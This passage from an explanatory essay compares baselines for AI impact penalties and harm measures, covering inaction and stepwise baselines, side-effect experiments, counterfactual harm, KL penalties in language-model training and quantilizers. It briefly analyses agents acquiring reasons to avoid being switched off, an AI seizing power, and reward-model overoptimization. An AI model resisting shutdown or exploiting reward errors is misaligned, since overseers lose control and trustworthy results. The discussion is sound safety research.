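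In the comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong objects that the agent also needs to know why killing a pedestrian is worse than making a pigeon fly away. Vika replies that the deviation measure should handle this, because hitting the pedestrian removes more options. The baseline only has to give the agent a reason to prevent the effects of its earlier actions.

### The trade-off and a proposed way out

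Vika draws a trade-off from these examples. Stepwise inaction removes every incentive for the agent to undo its own actions, including closing the door or stopping the car. Inaction gives the agent a reason to undo harmful effects, but also a reason to put the vase back on the belt. Whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether that effect is part of the task's purpose. Saving the vase is the purpose of taking it off the belt, but the open door is only a means of getting to the shop.

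Vika proposes using the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to protect the task's purpose. Instead of giving a single reward of 50, the designer could give a reward of 2 for every step on which the vase is whole. The penalty for keeping it whole is 1 per step, so the agent gains 1 per step by leaving it off the belt. Designers can't list everything an agent should not do, but it is more reasonable to expect them to specify what the task should achieve.

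Some designers may be unable to write such a reward. Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns a task reward. After the rescue, the vase would stay off the belt by default. This works only if rewards are rare and the designer doesn't also reward partial progress. The method still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end to include delayed effects.

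Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to relying on the task reward:

1. The states that follow a completed task may have bad side effects of their own. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore them. With the numbers above, the agent would accept any other harm that costs less than 1 per step in order to keep the vase whole.
2. Many tasks have no moment of completion. The agent collects rewards along the way, so the designer can't simply reward every state in which the task is done.
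3. An agent that continues to earn rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The baseline would prevent the agent from undoing anything that follows from reaching the goal, while still letting it undo other effects. For example, the agent could not put the vase back on the belt, because the vase stays whole as a result of being taken off. It could close the door, because the open door is not a consequence of arriving at the shop. This distinction gives the right result in both examples, but someone has to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues don't know how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state.

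Naiff and Goel describe a compromise between the two inaction baselines. The agent plans several steps at once, and the penalty compares the whole plan with doing nothing for the same number of steps. If the plan includes opening and closing the door, closing it reduces the penalty. The agent may still undo its task within the plan, and the penalty misses effects that appear after the plan ends. However, the agent has no reason to undo what it did years ago.

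The inaction baseline also does not fit the assumption in standard reinforcement learning methods that the reward depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property), because the baseline depends on how much time has passed. Vika suggests choosing one random state from the inaction rollout as a fixed baseline, or calculating a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole policy with inaction.

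| Property | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sushi alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves the rescued vase off the belt | Yes | Only with a suitable task reward or deviation measure | Yes |
| Counts the falling vase | Yes | Yes | Only with rollouts |
| Gives a reason to close the door or stop at the light | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doesn't depend on elapsed time | Yes | No | Yes |

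### Preferences that change over time

In another reply to Vika, Armstrong argues that the stepwise inaction penalty is inconsistent over time. An agent is inconsistent in this sense if it would pay now to restrict its later choices. Someone could exploit such an agent by selling it restrictions that benefit no one else.

Suppose a storeroom opens only at noon, and a robot gets a reward of 10 for going in to count the stock. The room also contains tools that would be worth 8 for the robot's auxiliary goal, which it can't pursue at all from outside. Going in therefore has an attainable utility penalty of 8, leaving the robot with a net reward of 2. If someone had disabled its gripper beforehand, it couldn't use the tools, so the penalty would be zero and it would keep the full 10. At eleven o'clock, the robot would give up as much as 8 in reward to have its gripper disabled, even though it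 only plans to count the stock.

A follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, concludes that the problem comes from deviation measures that depend on the best the agent could do later, not from the stepwise baseline restarting at every step. The storeroom example fits this conclusion, since the robot has the same incentive with the ordinary inaction baseline. A penalty that just counts broken vases wouldn't create this incentive under either baseline, because restricting the robot's later choices doesn't change the count.

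The robot may also be able to disable its own gripper. If this is an ordinary action, it has a penalty of 8 in the example, because the robot can no longer use the tools, and the saving disappears. According to the post, treating restrictions as part of the world doesn't solve the problem in general. An agent that isn't trying to change its later choices may still put itself in a situation where some of them are impossible.

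### Early experiments

The first experiments used grids with few states. For the 2019 version of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents for 10,000 episodes with different combinations of baseline and deviation measure. For each combination, they chose the best of eight penalty scales and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour, and 0 means interference or offsetting.

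With discounted relative reachability, the starting-state baseline scored 0 in the sushi world and the inaction baseline scored 0 in the vase world. Stepwise inaction performed well in both. Agents without a penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98 in these worlds, so the wrong baseline was much worse than no penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested versions of attainable utility preservation in five small worlds. The agents in the table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

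| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a crate without trapping it in a corner | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reach the goal without bumping into a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Leave the off-switch alone | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Rescue a vase and don't put it back | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Don't stop a pallet moving towards a person | Fail | Pass | Pass |

A stepwise agent that had no model, and so could not use rollouts, failed the off-switch test. In Krakovna and colleagues' own off-switch experiment, agents with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone. The scale of the penalty may explain the difference, because Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent also left the switch alone when the scale was above 1.

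None of the five worlds requires an agent to prevent a harm it has set in motion, as in the door example. Passing all five is therefore good evidence that stepwise inaction avoids interference and unwanted offsetting, but the worlds do not test for the baseline's main weakness.

The 2020 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues isolate the effect of adding a baseline. Their agents received an extra reward for staying able to complete random future tasks. In one version, a future task counted only to the extent that the agent could also have completed it after doing nothing from the start. In a deterministic environment, this version creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

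When a neural network estimated the extra reward, agents without the baseline interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode on average, and agents with it 0.05 times. In a world with a vase in the way, which ordinary agents always broke, both versions caused 0.12 side effects per episode. The baseline removed most of the interference without making side effects more common.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, whose worlds have billions of possible states. The grids contain patterns of living cells that grow and die by fixed rules, and some tasks also have sources that create new cells at random. The agents earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells. The side-effect score measured how much the agents disturbed green cells unrelated to the task, relative to SafeLife's inaction baseline.

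Attainable utility preservation used the stepwise inaction baseline and a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from images collected during random exploration. The table compares this method with an agent trained without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |
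| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with random sources | 39% | 111% of the ordinary agent's |

Turner and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. In the three tasks without random sources, these agents caused few side effects, often fewer than the agents with attainable utility preservation, but they earned less reward. In the fourth task, which had random sources, they wandered and usually earned no reward. This fits the argument against starting-state baselines in changing worlds, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline because the two penalties also used different deviation measures.

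The results had other limits. Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same worlds they had trained in. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked no better than using one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. When they raised the penalty scale far enough, the agents stopped moving. Calculating relative reachability exactly would have been impractical in worlds this large, because it compares every pair of states.

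### Recent uses and language-model agents

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still uses stepwise inaction with random auxiliary goals. Its test is based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats in its way, and in some worlds a person is trapped in a vat.

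In the simplest world without a trapped person, an ordinary agent left 4% of vats whole, while an agent with the penalty left 99.5% whole. But in the four worlds with a trapped person, the penalty alone led to a rescue in at most 0.3% of episodes. The agent isn't penalized for leaving the person trapped, because they would stay trapped if it did nothing, but it is penalized for smashing the vat.

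Tong and colleagues added a second term that uses the same baseline but rewards improvements in what the other person could achieve and penalizes losses. With both terms, the agent rescued the person in at least 99.5% of episodes and still avoided smashing vats when nobody was trapped. The stepwise baseline could therefore stay the same, but the agent needed a reason to improve on it. Rewarding improvements could also bring interference back, because in some situations an agent could earn this reward by preventing what other people are trying to do.

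*RLVP* (2026) reports the same pull towards doing nothing in training with penalties, and calls it the "inaction trap". In its experiments, agents trained on a penalty with no reward for results ended with a success rate of zero in every run. The paper recommends penalizing only actions, never omissions, and pairing each penalty with a reward for meeting the corresponding requirement. With an inaction baseline, a similar trap is unavoidable when the penalty is the only signal, because doing nothing always gets the best possible score.

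Designers of language-model agents can describe harm in words or let people judge it, without listing every state an agent could reach. Naiff and Goel suggested in 2023 that a model could learn what counts as high impact from human ratings, perhaps with a separate classifier. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents that received a harm penalty and repeated feedback about harm sometimes found a safer way to help, such as granting narrower permissions. They also sometimes made no change, even when the requested favour was safe.

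## What counts as doing nothing

Both inaction baselines need an action that amounts to doing nothing. In a small grid world, that action is skipping a turn. For a system that controls a real machine, doing nothing could mean that it sends no command, that nobody ever switched it on, or that a person or another system does the job instead.

### A car already moving

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead of it on a motorway. A collision is 8 seconds away, but the system is designed on the assumption that Bob, the person in the car, needs 10 seconds to take control. The system steers into the safety fence, mildly injuring Bob. Let his outcome be worth 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car. Suppose an average driver would pass the obstacle unhurt seven times in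 ten and hit it otherwise.

| Default | What would have happened | Value for Bob | Effect of steering into the fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sends no command | The car hits the obstacle | 0 | +0.5 |
| Nobody switched the system on | Bob is driving, alert, and passes the obstacle | 1 | −0.5 |
| An average driver does the job | Unhurt in 70% of cases | 0.7 | −0.2 |

An engineer deciding whether to keep this manoeuvre in the software should compare it with sending no command. Bob, deciding whether to use the system at all, should compare it with driving the car himself. A regulator who wants to know whether the roads are getting safer might use the average driver as the baseline.

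Even the effect of "no command" depends on how the designer defined the controls. If commands are changes in speed, as in Vika's red-light example, a car that receives none keeps going at the same speed. If commands are pedal positions, a command of zero lets the car coast. A car that starts at 30 metres per second and slows by half a metre per second each second would hit the obstacle only about half a second later than one that kept its speed. On an empty road, it would stop after a minute, 900 metres behind the other car.

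Inaction is the dangerous choice here. Penalizing every departure from the no-command baseline would punish the system for saving Bob from the collision. Lindner and colleagues consider this problem most serious for the stepwise baseline, which assumes the system does nothing from the latest moment onward, but a baseline that starts earlier is also unsafe if the system takes over a car that is already moving. They suggest that experts could design a default policy known to be safe, but warn that this is slow and sometimes impossible. Beckers and colleagues mention one candidate, a standard under which the car alerts the driver, waits 10 seconds, then flashes its lights, slows down and stops. Bob's car would crash during the wait, though the standard is sensible on a quiet road.

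### Never switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein use as their baseline the world in which a blocked signal keeps the AI off. They point out that the AI's designers expected it to start, so they would probably try again. The baseline world would then contain the same AI a few minutes later. If the restarted AI would seize power, then a world where the AI seizes power now differs from the baseline mainly in timing. They suggest making the AI disregard later attempts to start it, but leave the details to other work.

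People may also react to seeing the AI run, regardless of what it does. Armstrong and Levinstein would therefore seal it in a box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is on. The world where the AI is on then differs from the world where it is off only because of the AI's decisions.

But a useful AI has to produce some output, and any coherent message would reveal that it is on. They propose putting a substitute in the box, such as a person or a chatbot, to answer if the AI stays off. The AI then has the least impact when it imitates the substitute perfectly, which is safe but adds nothing. To get more from the AI, they would compare only the worlds in which the advice turns out well. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random draw picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock beats all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good.

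The announcement has a probability of 1/1,000 without the AI. An AI that makes it certain exerts about 10 bits of optimization relative to the random draw. Its impact can still be low, because the penalty compares the world with the AI to one where the random draw happened to pick the same winner.

In the comments on Vika's post, Alex Turner also suggests a substitute for the stepwise baseline, which is to train a "dumber" policy and use it in place of inaction. For Bob's car, this might be a basic system that keeps its lane and brakes for obstacles, and the baseline would then be as safe as that system.

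### When every action changes the weather

Weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that almost any movement eventually changes it. Suppose a region has 20 villages, each with a 30% chance of rain on a particular day next month, and any movement by a delivery robot makes that day's weather independent of what it would have been. Each village then has a 42% chance of getting different weather than if the robot had stayed still, so 8.4 villages differ on average.

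The robot earns 10 for making its delivery, or 12 if it takes a shortcut that breaks a dam and floods one village. The table shows the average deviation from the world where it stands still, under three descriptions of the region.

| What the description includes | Stands still | Delivers safely | Takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and flooding in each village | 0 | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| Flooding in each village | 0 | 0 | 1 |
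| Average water depth in the region, to the nearest metre | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the most detailed description, the robot takes the shortcut if the penalty scale is below about 1.28 and stands still if it is higher, so no scale makes it deliver safely. This matches Lindner and colleagues' prediction that in sensitive environments the agent either does nothing or is not usefully restrained. If the description includes only flooding, any scale above 2 produces a safe delivery. If it gives the average water depth instead, the robot takes the shortcut at every scale. The choice of coarse description therefore determines whether the flood counts at all, and someone who wants the robot to score well could choose one that leaves the flood out.

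Comparing probabilities instead of single histories removes the rain from the score, but only while the robot can't forecast it. A robot with a perfect weather model knows which villages will get rain because it moved, so those differences count in the score again. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's limited foresight makes their approach easier. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the problem gets worse as agents become better at predicting consequences, an ability they also need to avoid side effects.

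Armstrong and Levinstein's huge list of unrelated variables is meant to be hard to evade, since an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. The designer still has to leave out variables tied too closely to whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity consumption, although the whole country's consumption might be suitable. Adding variables also gives chaotic effects more chances to show up. Lindner and colleagues add that even coarse features can be sensitive to small actions, and that an advanced system may change its own description of the world.

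They think the deviation measure should handle the remaining cases by counting a hurricane as worse than an ordinary change in the weather. That seems right, but it requires the designer to say which effects matter, and impact penalties were meant to make that unnecessary.

### Harm relative to a default action

A definition of harm needs a similar comparison. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action $\bar a$. The expected harm of an action $a$ is

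$$\text{harm}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U_{\bar a} - U_a)\big],$$

where $U_a$ and $U_{\bar a}$ are the person's utilities under the two actions. Benefit has the same formula with the utilities exchanged. Benefit minus harm equals the difference in average utility, so two actions with the same average can differ in how many people they harm.

In their example, half of all patients with a disease recover untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Suppose there is also a cheap drug that cures 20% and has no effect on the rest, and that all these responses are independent. The table gives the expected numbers per 100 patients.

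| Choice | Survivors | Compared with no treatment | Compared with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 helped, 0 harmed | 0 helped, 30 harmed |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 helped, 0 harmed | 0 helped, 0 harmed |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 helped, 10 harmed | 16 helped, 16 harmed |
| Cheap drug | 60 | 10 helped, 0 harmed | 4 helped, 24 harmed |

Compared with no treatment, the cheap drug saves 10 people and harms nobody. If treatment 1 is the standard care, giving the cheap drug instead causes 24 deaths and prevents 4. Both descriptions are accurate, but the drug's maker will prefer the first because it includes no deaths.

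For Richens and colleagues, a question about harm has to specify the default action, just as a clinical trial has to specify what the control group receives. A doctor who gives nothing when guidelines require treatment 1 harms 30 of every 100 patients, while a bystander with no duty of care who also gives nothing harms none, because the bystander's default is not to treat.

The choice of default can change a practical decision. Richens and colleagues measured expected harm in a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data, with a dose of zero as the default. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect on symptoms. With the usual dose as the default, the calculation would instead count as harmed the patients who do worse because their dose is lower.

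Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the result is worse than this level and the action caused that result instead of a better one. Failing to tip a waiter is harmful in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. In another example, a patient dies because a diagnostic system missed an operable tumour. The family compares the outcome with a human doctor's diagnosis, while the hospital argues that the system is better overall and that only outcomes possible under the system should count. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default and don't try to settle it.

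### Pre-emption and omission

Philosophers have long objected to judging harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before another thief, Eve, would have taken them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so by this comparison Alice did not harm him. This is the problem of pre-emption. Beckers and colleagues give a military example, in which a drone bombs a refugee camp that a rebel group was about to destroy.

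The reply is to keep some of the actual facts fixed. Eve did not rob Bob, so we imagine that Alice leaves him alone and Eve still doesn't rob him. In that case Bob keeps his clubs, so by this comparison Alice has harmed him.

But someone has to decide which facts to hold fixed. Richens and colleagues compare two cases with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. If we hold Eve's inaction fixed, Alice harms Bob in both cases. If we let Eve act, Alice harms him in neither. Most people would condemn the theft but not the shooting, so they hold Eve's inaction fixed in the first case and let her act in the second.

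Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result. Their own definition considers every way of keeping actual facts fixed. Richens and colleagues think this definition finds harm too easily, and they give a counterexample. An officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and a sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier. But if we keep fixed the fact that the second sniper didn't shoot, a rescue would have succeeded. The officer therefore counts as having harmed the soldier, even though no rescue attempt could have saved him.

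The motorway case has the same difficulty. The car never hit the obstacle. If we keep that fact fixed, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the system harmed him, provided that being unhurt is the default. Beckers and colleagues add a category of "strict harm", which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse. The manufacturer can argue that the swerve was not strictly harmful, because the only other option was the collision. Bob can reply that the system could also have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If he is right, adding this third option makes the harm strict. The verdict depends on the list of available actions as well as on the default.

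The other objection concerns omissions. If Alice doesn't give Bob her golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but she has only failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues make "no gift" the default, so keeping the clubs does not count as harm. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, and keeping them harms him. This gives the right answers, but only because the modeller has put Alice's obligations into the default.

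A default based on obligations can also hide harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who correctly prescribes a standard medicine, to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If prescribing that medicine is the default, the doctor's action matches it, so the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, not a judgment that the doctor acted well. Anyone who wants to know what the medicine did should compare it with no medicine.

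### Estimating harm from data

Each patient either receives a treatment or doesn't, so data can't directly show who would have done better under the default. A trial of treatment 2 would find that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients recover. Given those rates, the treatment could harm anywhere from 0 to 20 of every 100 patients.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* handles this by assuming a correlation $\rho$ between a person's outcomes under the two actions. If the outcomes are normally distributed, with means $r_a$ and $r_{a'}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_{a'}$, the share of people who do worse under $a$ than under the reference action $a'$ is

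$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_{a'} - r_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Suppose an action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 2. It then harms 36% of people if $\rho$ is 0, 31% if $\rho$ is 0.5 and 13% if $\rho$ is 0.9. The data can't determine $\rho$, so the paper recommends trying a range of values.

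In the paper's example with four patients, operating at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would. Operating only at the first stage reduces the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

The paper also tests the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. Assuming no correlation, when the method subtracted five times the harm rate from each outcome, the average outcome fell to 5.11 and the harm rate to 8%. With the same penalty, higher correlations gave harm rates of about 11%, so the large reduction doesn't depend on $\rho$. However, the experiment used the same reference treatment throughout, and the medical table above suggests that changing it could matter more than changing the correlation.

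### What happens or what ought to happen

In the comments on Vika's post, adamShimi asks whether an impact measure should also judge whether its baseline is good. If the default is good, an agent should be penalized for changing it, but if the default is that a pedestrian dies, the agent should act differently. Vika replies that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen, and is only meant to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment.

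adamShimi still feels that killing someone by doing nothing differs from not killing someone by doing nothing. Vika thinks the word "killing" is responsible for this. If nobody deploys the agent and a person dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

Vika's reply is convincing for an agent that nobody deployed, but less so for one that is already driving. In the red-light example, the pedestrian would be safe if the agent had never accelerated the car. Sending no command and never having been switched on are different defaults, and only the second supports the reply. adamShimi proposes comparing both possible futures with the present, in which the pedestrian is alive. Turner objects that an agent judged this way would have a strong reason to avoid being switched off, because at present it is on.

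A descriptive default is easier to defend when measuring how much difference a system made. People can check it against records or experiments, and it doesn't change when they disagree about duties. Blame and compensation need a normative default, as the shop assistant example shows. A penalty during training can use a descriptive default if the designer puts duties, such as stopping for pedestrians, into the task reward.

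A normative default that follows custom can also be manipulated. Once enough customers stop tipping, waiters no longer expect a tip, and withholding one no longer counts as harm. A company whose system gives poor service for long enough could lower the standard by which people judge it.

### Fixing the default in advance

Chen's insurance contract sets the safe default before anyone sees the toll. The default is the action that keeps the same purpose while committing the agent to the least in the outside world. For example, the agent saves a draft instead of sending an email, prepares a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice, and records a proposed deletion instead of deleting a database table.

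These defaults are easier to specify than "nothing", but the contract could still name a bad one from the start. Suppose the default for Bob's car is "send no command", with a risk of 90, while steering into the fence has a risk of 50 and another manoeuvre has a risk of 20. Both alternatives are safer than the default, so their tolls are negative. Chen's rule charges nothing for actions that reduce risk, so the toll gives the system no reason to choose the manoeuvre with a risk of 20 over the fence. If that manoeuvre were the default, the toll for steering into the fence would be 30. An insurer has a financial reason to insist on the better default, which offers some protection if the insurer understands the risks.

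The toll also depends on what the agent is expected to do next, the measure of risk, the boundary of the account and the set of models used to predict losses. Chen says the toll is not unique until the contract fixes all of these. Operators may still try to relabel one action as another with the same economic effect, so the scheme needs audits as well as a fixed default.

Like Oberman's model of reliance, a contract that names a person as the default has a problem when that person's skills fade. Suppose Bob avoided nine in ten motorway hazards when he bought the car but, after five years of letting it drive, avoids only six in ten. A system that avoids eight in ten is better than Bob is now, but worse than he was when he bought the car.

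Bob's current driving ability is the right default for deciding whether he should switch the system off tonight. It is a poor default for judging whether buying the system was a good idea, because the system looks better as his driving gets worse. A contract could instead use similar drivers who never bought the system and retest them each year. That default would account for changes in roads and traffic without crediting the system for Bob's lost skills, but it would stop working once nearly everyone had bought the system.

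## A trained model or a person as the reference

Someone who can't model what the world would be like without the system can instead compare the system's behaviour with that of an existing model or person. A language model is a convenient reference because it assigns a probability to every text it might write. Developers have used this kind of baseline to train many language models.

### The penalty for leaving the reference

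Developers usually start with a model that imitates human text. They ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then use reinforcement learning to increase the first model's reward, often with a penalty for departing from the version they started with. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the goal is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

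The solution is an exponential tilting of the reference, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, explain:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose one in ten of the reference's answers is good and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. If $\beta$ is 0.5, tilting multiplies the odds of a good answer by about 7.4, which raises its probability to 0.45. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the probability rises above 0.999. An answer that the reference never gives stays impossible at any $\beta$.

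The penalty exists because the reward model learned from answers like the reference's and may be wrong about unfamiliar ones. The departure $D$ also came to be used as a measure of optimization, for a reason given in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. If we draw samples from the reference until one falls in some chosen set, $D$ is the negative logarithm of the set's probability. When the set contains every outcome above some standard, this is the improbability score for just meeting that standard.

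Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used departure to study what happens when a model optimizes an imperfect reward too hard. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. As they optimized against a smaller model, the score from the large model first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the departure, this score was roughly $d(a - bd)$ when they kept the best of several samples, and $d(a - b\log d)$ when they used reinforcement learning. Under the first formula, the whole gain is lost once the departure reaches four times its value at the peak. They chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats of departure, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats.

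Reinforcement learning needed a much larger departure from the reference model than sampling did to reach the same score. Some changes to a model increase this departure without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can affect the reward a lot. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using departure to compare how much different methods optimize.

### Keeping the best of 16

If we draw $n$ samples from the reference and keep the one with the highest reward, the usual formula for the departure is

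$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n} \text{ nats}.$$

For 16 samples, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits.

We can also use the reference as the default distribution for the improbability score. If a share $u$ of the reference's outputs are at least as good as the one we kept, the score is $\log_2(1/u)$. A single random sample averages 1.44 bits, as does any world the AI hasn't acted on, if its range of outcomes is continuous. The best of $n$ samples averages $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ nats, or 3.38 nats (4.88 bits) when $n$ is 16.

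The two measures give different results for the same output because the score depends on how rarely the reference does at least as well, while the departure depends on how many times more often the new policy produces that particular output than the reference does. For the best of 16, that ratio is $16(1-u)^{15}$.

| Output kept | Improbability score | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| At the top 1% mark | 6.64 bits | 3.78 bits |
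| At the top 10% mark | 3.32 bits | 1.72 bits |
| At the median | 1 bit | −11 bits |
| Average over the best of 16 | 4.88 bits | 2.65 bits |

The ratio never exceeds 16, so no output can add more than 4 bits to the departure. The improbability score has no such limit. Part of the gap between the two measures comes from the score's credit for luck, but subtracting the 1.44 bits that a random sample scores on average still leaves 3.43 bits for the best of 16, compared with a departure of 2.65 bits. Departure also doesn't measure progress toward the goal. Keeping the worst of 16 samples gives the same departure as keeping the best, but an average score of only 0.09 bits.

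Beirami and colleagues proved that the usual formula for how far best-of-n sampling departs from the reference gives only an upper limit. Suppose the reference has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The best of 16 samples is almost certainly the better output, and the departure is just under 1 bit. It can't exceed 1 bit however many samples we draw, although the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every output is very improbable, as with long texts. For 16 samples, the error in nats is at most 480 times the probability of the most likely output.

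### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the reference's actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to the reference's probabilities. If the reference is a person and $q = 1/16$, the quantilizer behaves as that person does on the best sixteenth of occasions, as ranked by the utility function.

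No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the reference. If $c(a)$ is the harm from action $a$, and harm is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac1q \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,c(a),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of choosing $a$. This is true even if the designer has no idea which actions are harmful. A commenter on *Explained Simply* describes Taylor's theorem that no other method does better when all we know about the harm is a limit on the reference's expected loss. The commenter also suggests keeping the best of $N$ samples as a simpler approximation. Since that makes no output more than $N$ times as likely, the best of 16 has the same cap as a quantilizer with $q = 1/16$.

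Suppose a trader has a one-in-a-million chance each day of doing something that crashes the market. Over ten years, the risk is about 0.4%. A quantilizer with $q = 1/16$ that uses this trader as its reference could raise the daily chance to 16 in a million and the ten-year risk to 5.7%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the crash. This 16-fold cap is useful only if we can tolerate 16 times the reference's expected harm. The reference also has to do the job well about one time in 16. If good trades are much rarer, $q$ has to be smaller, which raises the cap.

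The cap can also fail when harm builds up over several decisions. Suppose a crash requires the same unusual trade five days in a row, and the trader makes that trade on 5% of days, independently. The chance of a crash over any given five days is about 3 in 10 million. A quantilizer that chooses separately each day could make the trade 80% of the time, which raises the chance to 33%. Applying the quantilizer to whole five-day plans would again cap the increase in crash risk at a factor of 16, but the designer would then need to know how likely the trader is to follow each plan.

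A limit on relative entropy is much weaker than a cap on how much each action's probability can rise, because relative entropy is an average over actions. Picking the best of 16 samples from the reference can raise a one-in-a-million action's probability to at most 16 in a million. That policy's relative entropy from the reference is 2.65 bits, and another policy with the same relative entropy could raise the action's probability to about 17%.

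### Rewards with heavy tails

The weakness of an average matters most when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a reward above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. They prove that a policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while departing arbitrarily little from the reference.

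For example, suppose the reference's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ for every $t \ge 1$. Its average reward is then 2, and its rewards above $t$ average $2t$. The table shows two policies that produce extreme rewards more often than the reference but otherwise behave like it.

| Rewards made more common | Probability under the reference | New probability | Average reward | Departure |
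|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | About 22 | 0.082 nats |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | About 22 | 0.00015 nats |

If the extreme rewards are errors, the second policy is no more useful than the reference, because 99,999 of every 100,000 outputs still come from the reference distribution. Tightening the penalty favours rarer and larger errors.

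The penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's real usefulness. Gradually relaxing it then raises usefulness as far as we like, provided usefulness has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, and the rewards looked light-tailed in most of their samples, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have moved the model more than 13 nats from the baseline and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

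These reward models therefore showed little sign of the problem. But the errors probably aren't independent of usefulness, and other rewards, such as money, may have heavy tails. A reward with an upper limit avoids this failure. A quantilizer still fails this way because selecting for extreme rewards mostly selects errors, but its cap on harm continues to apply.

### When the reference is an imitation

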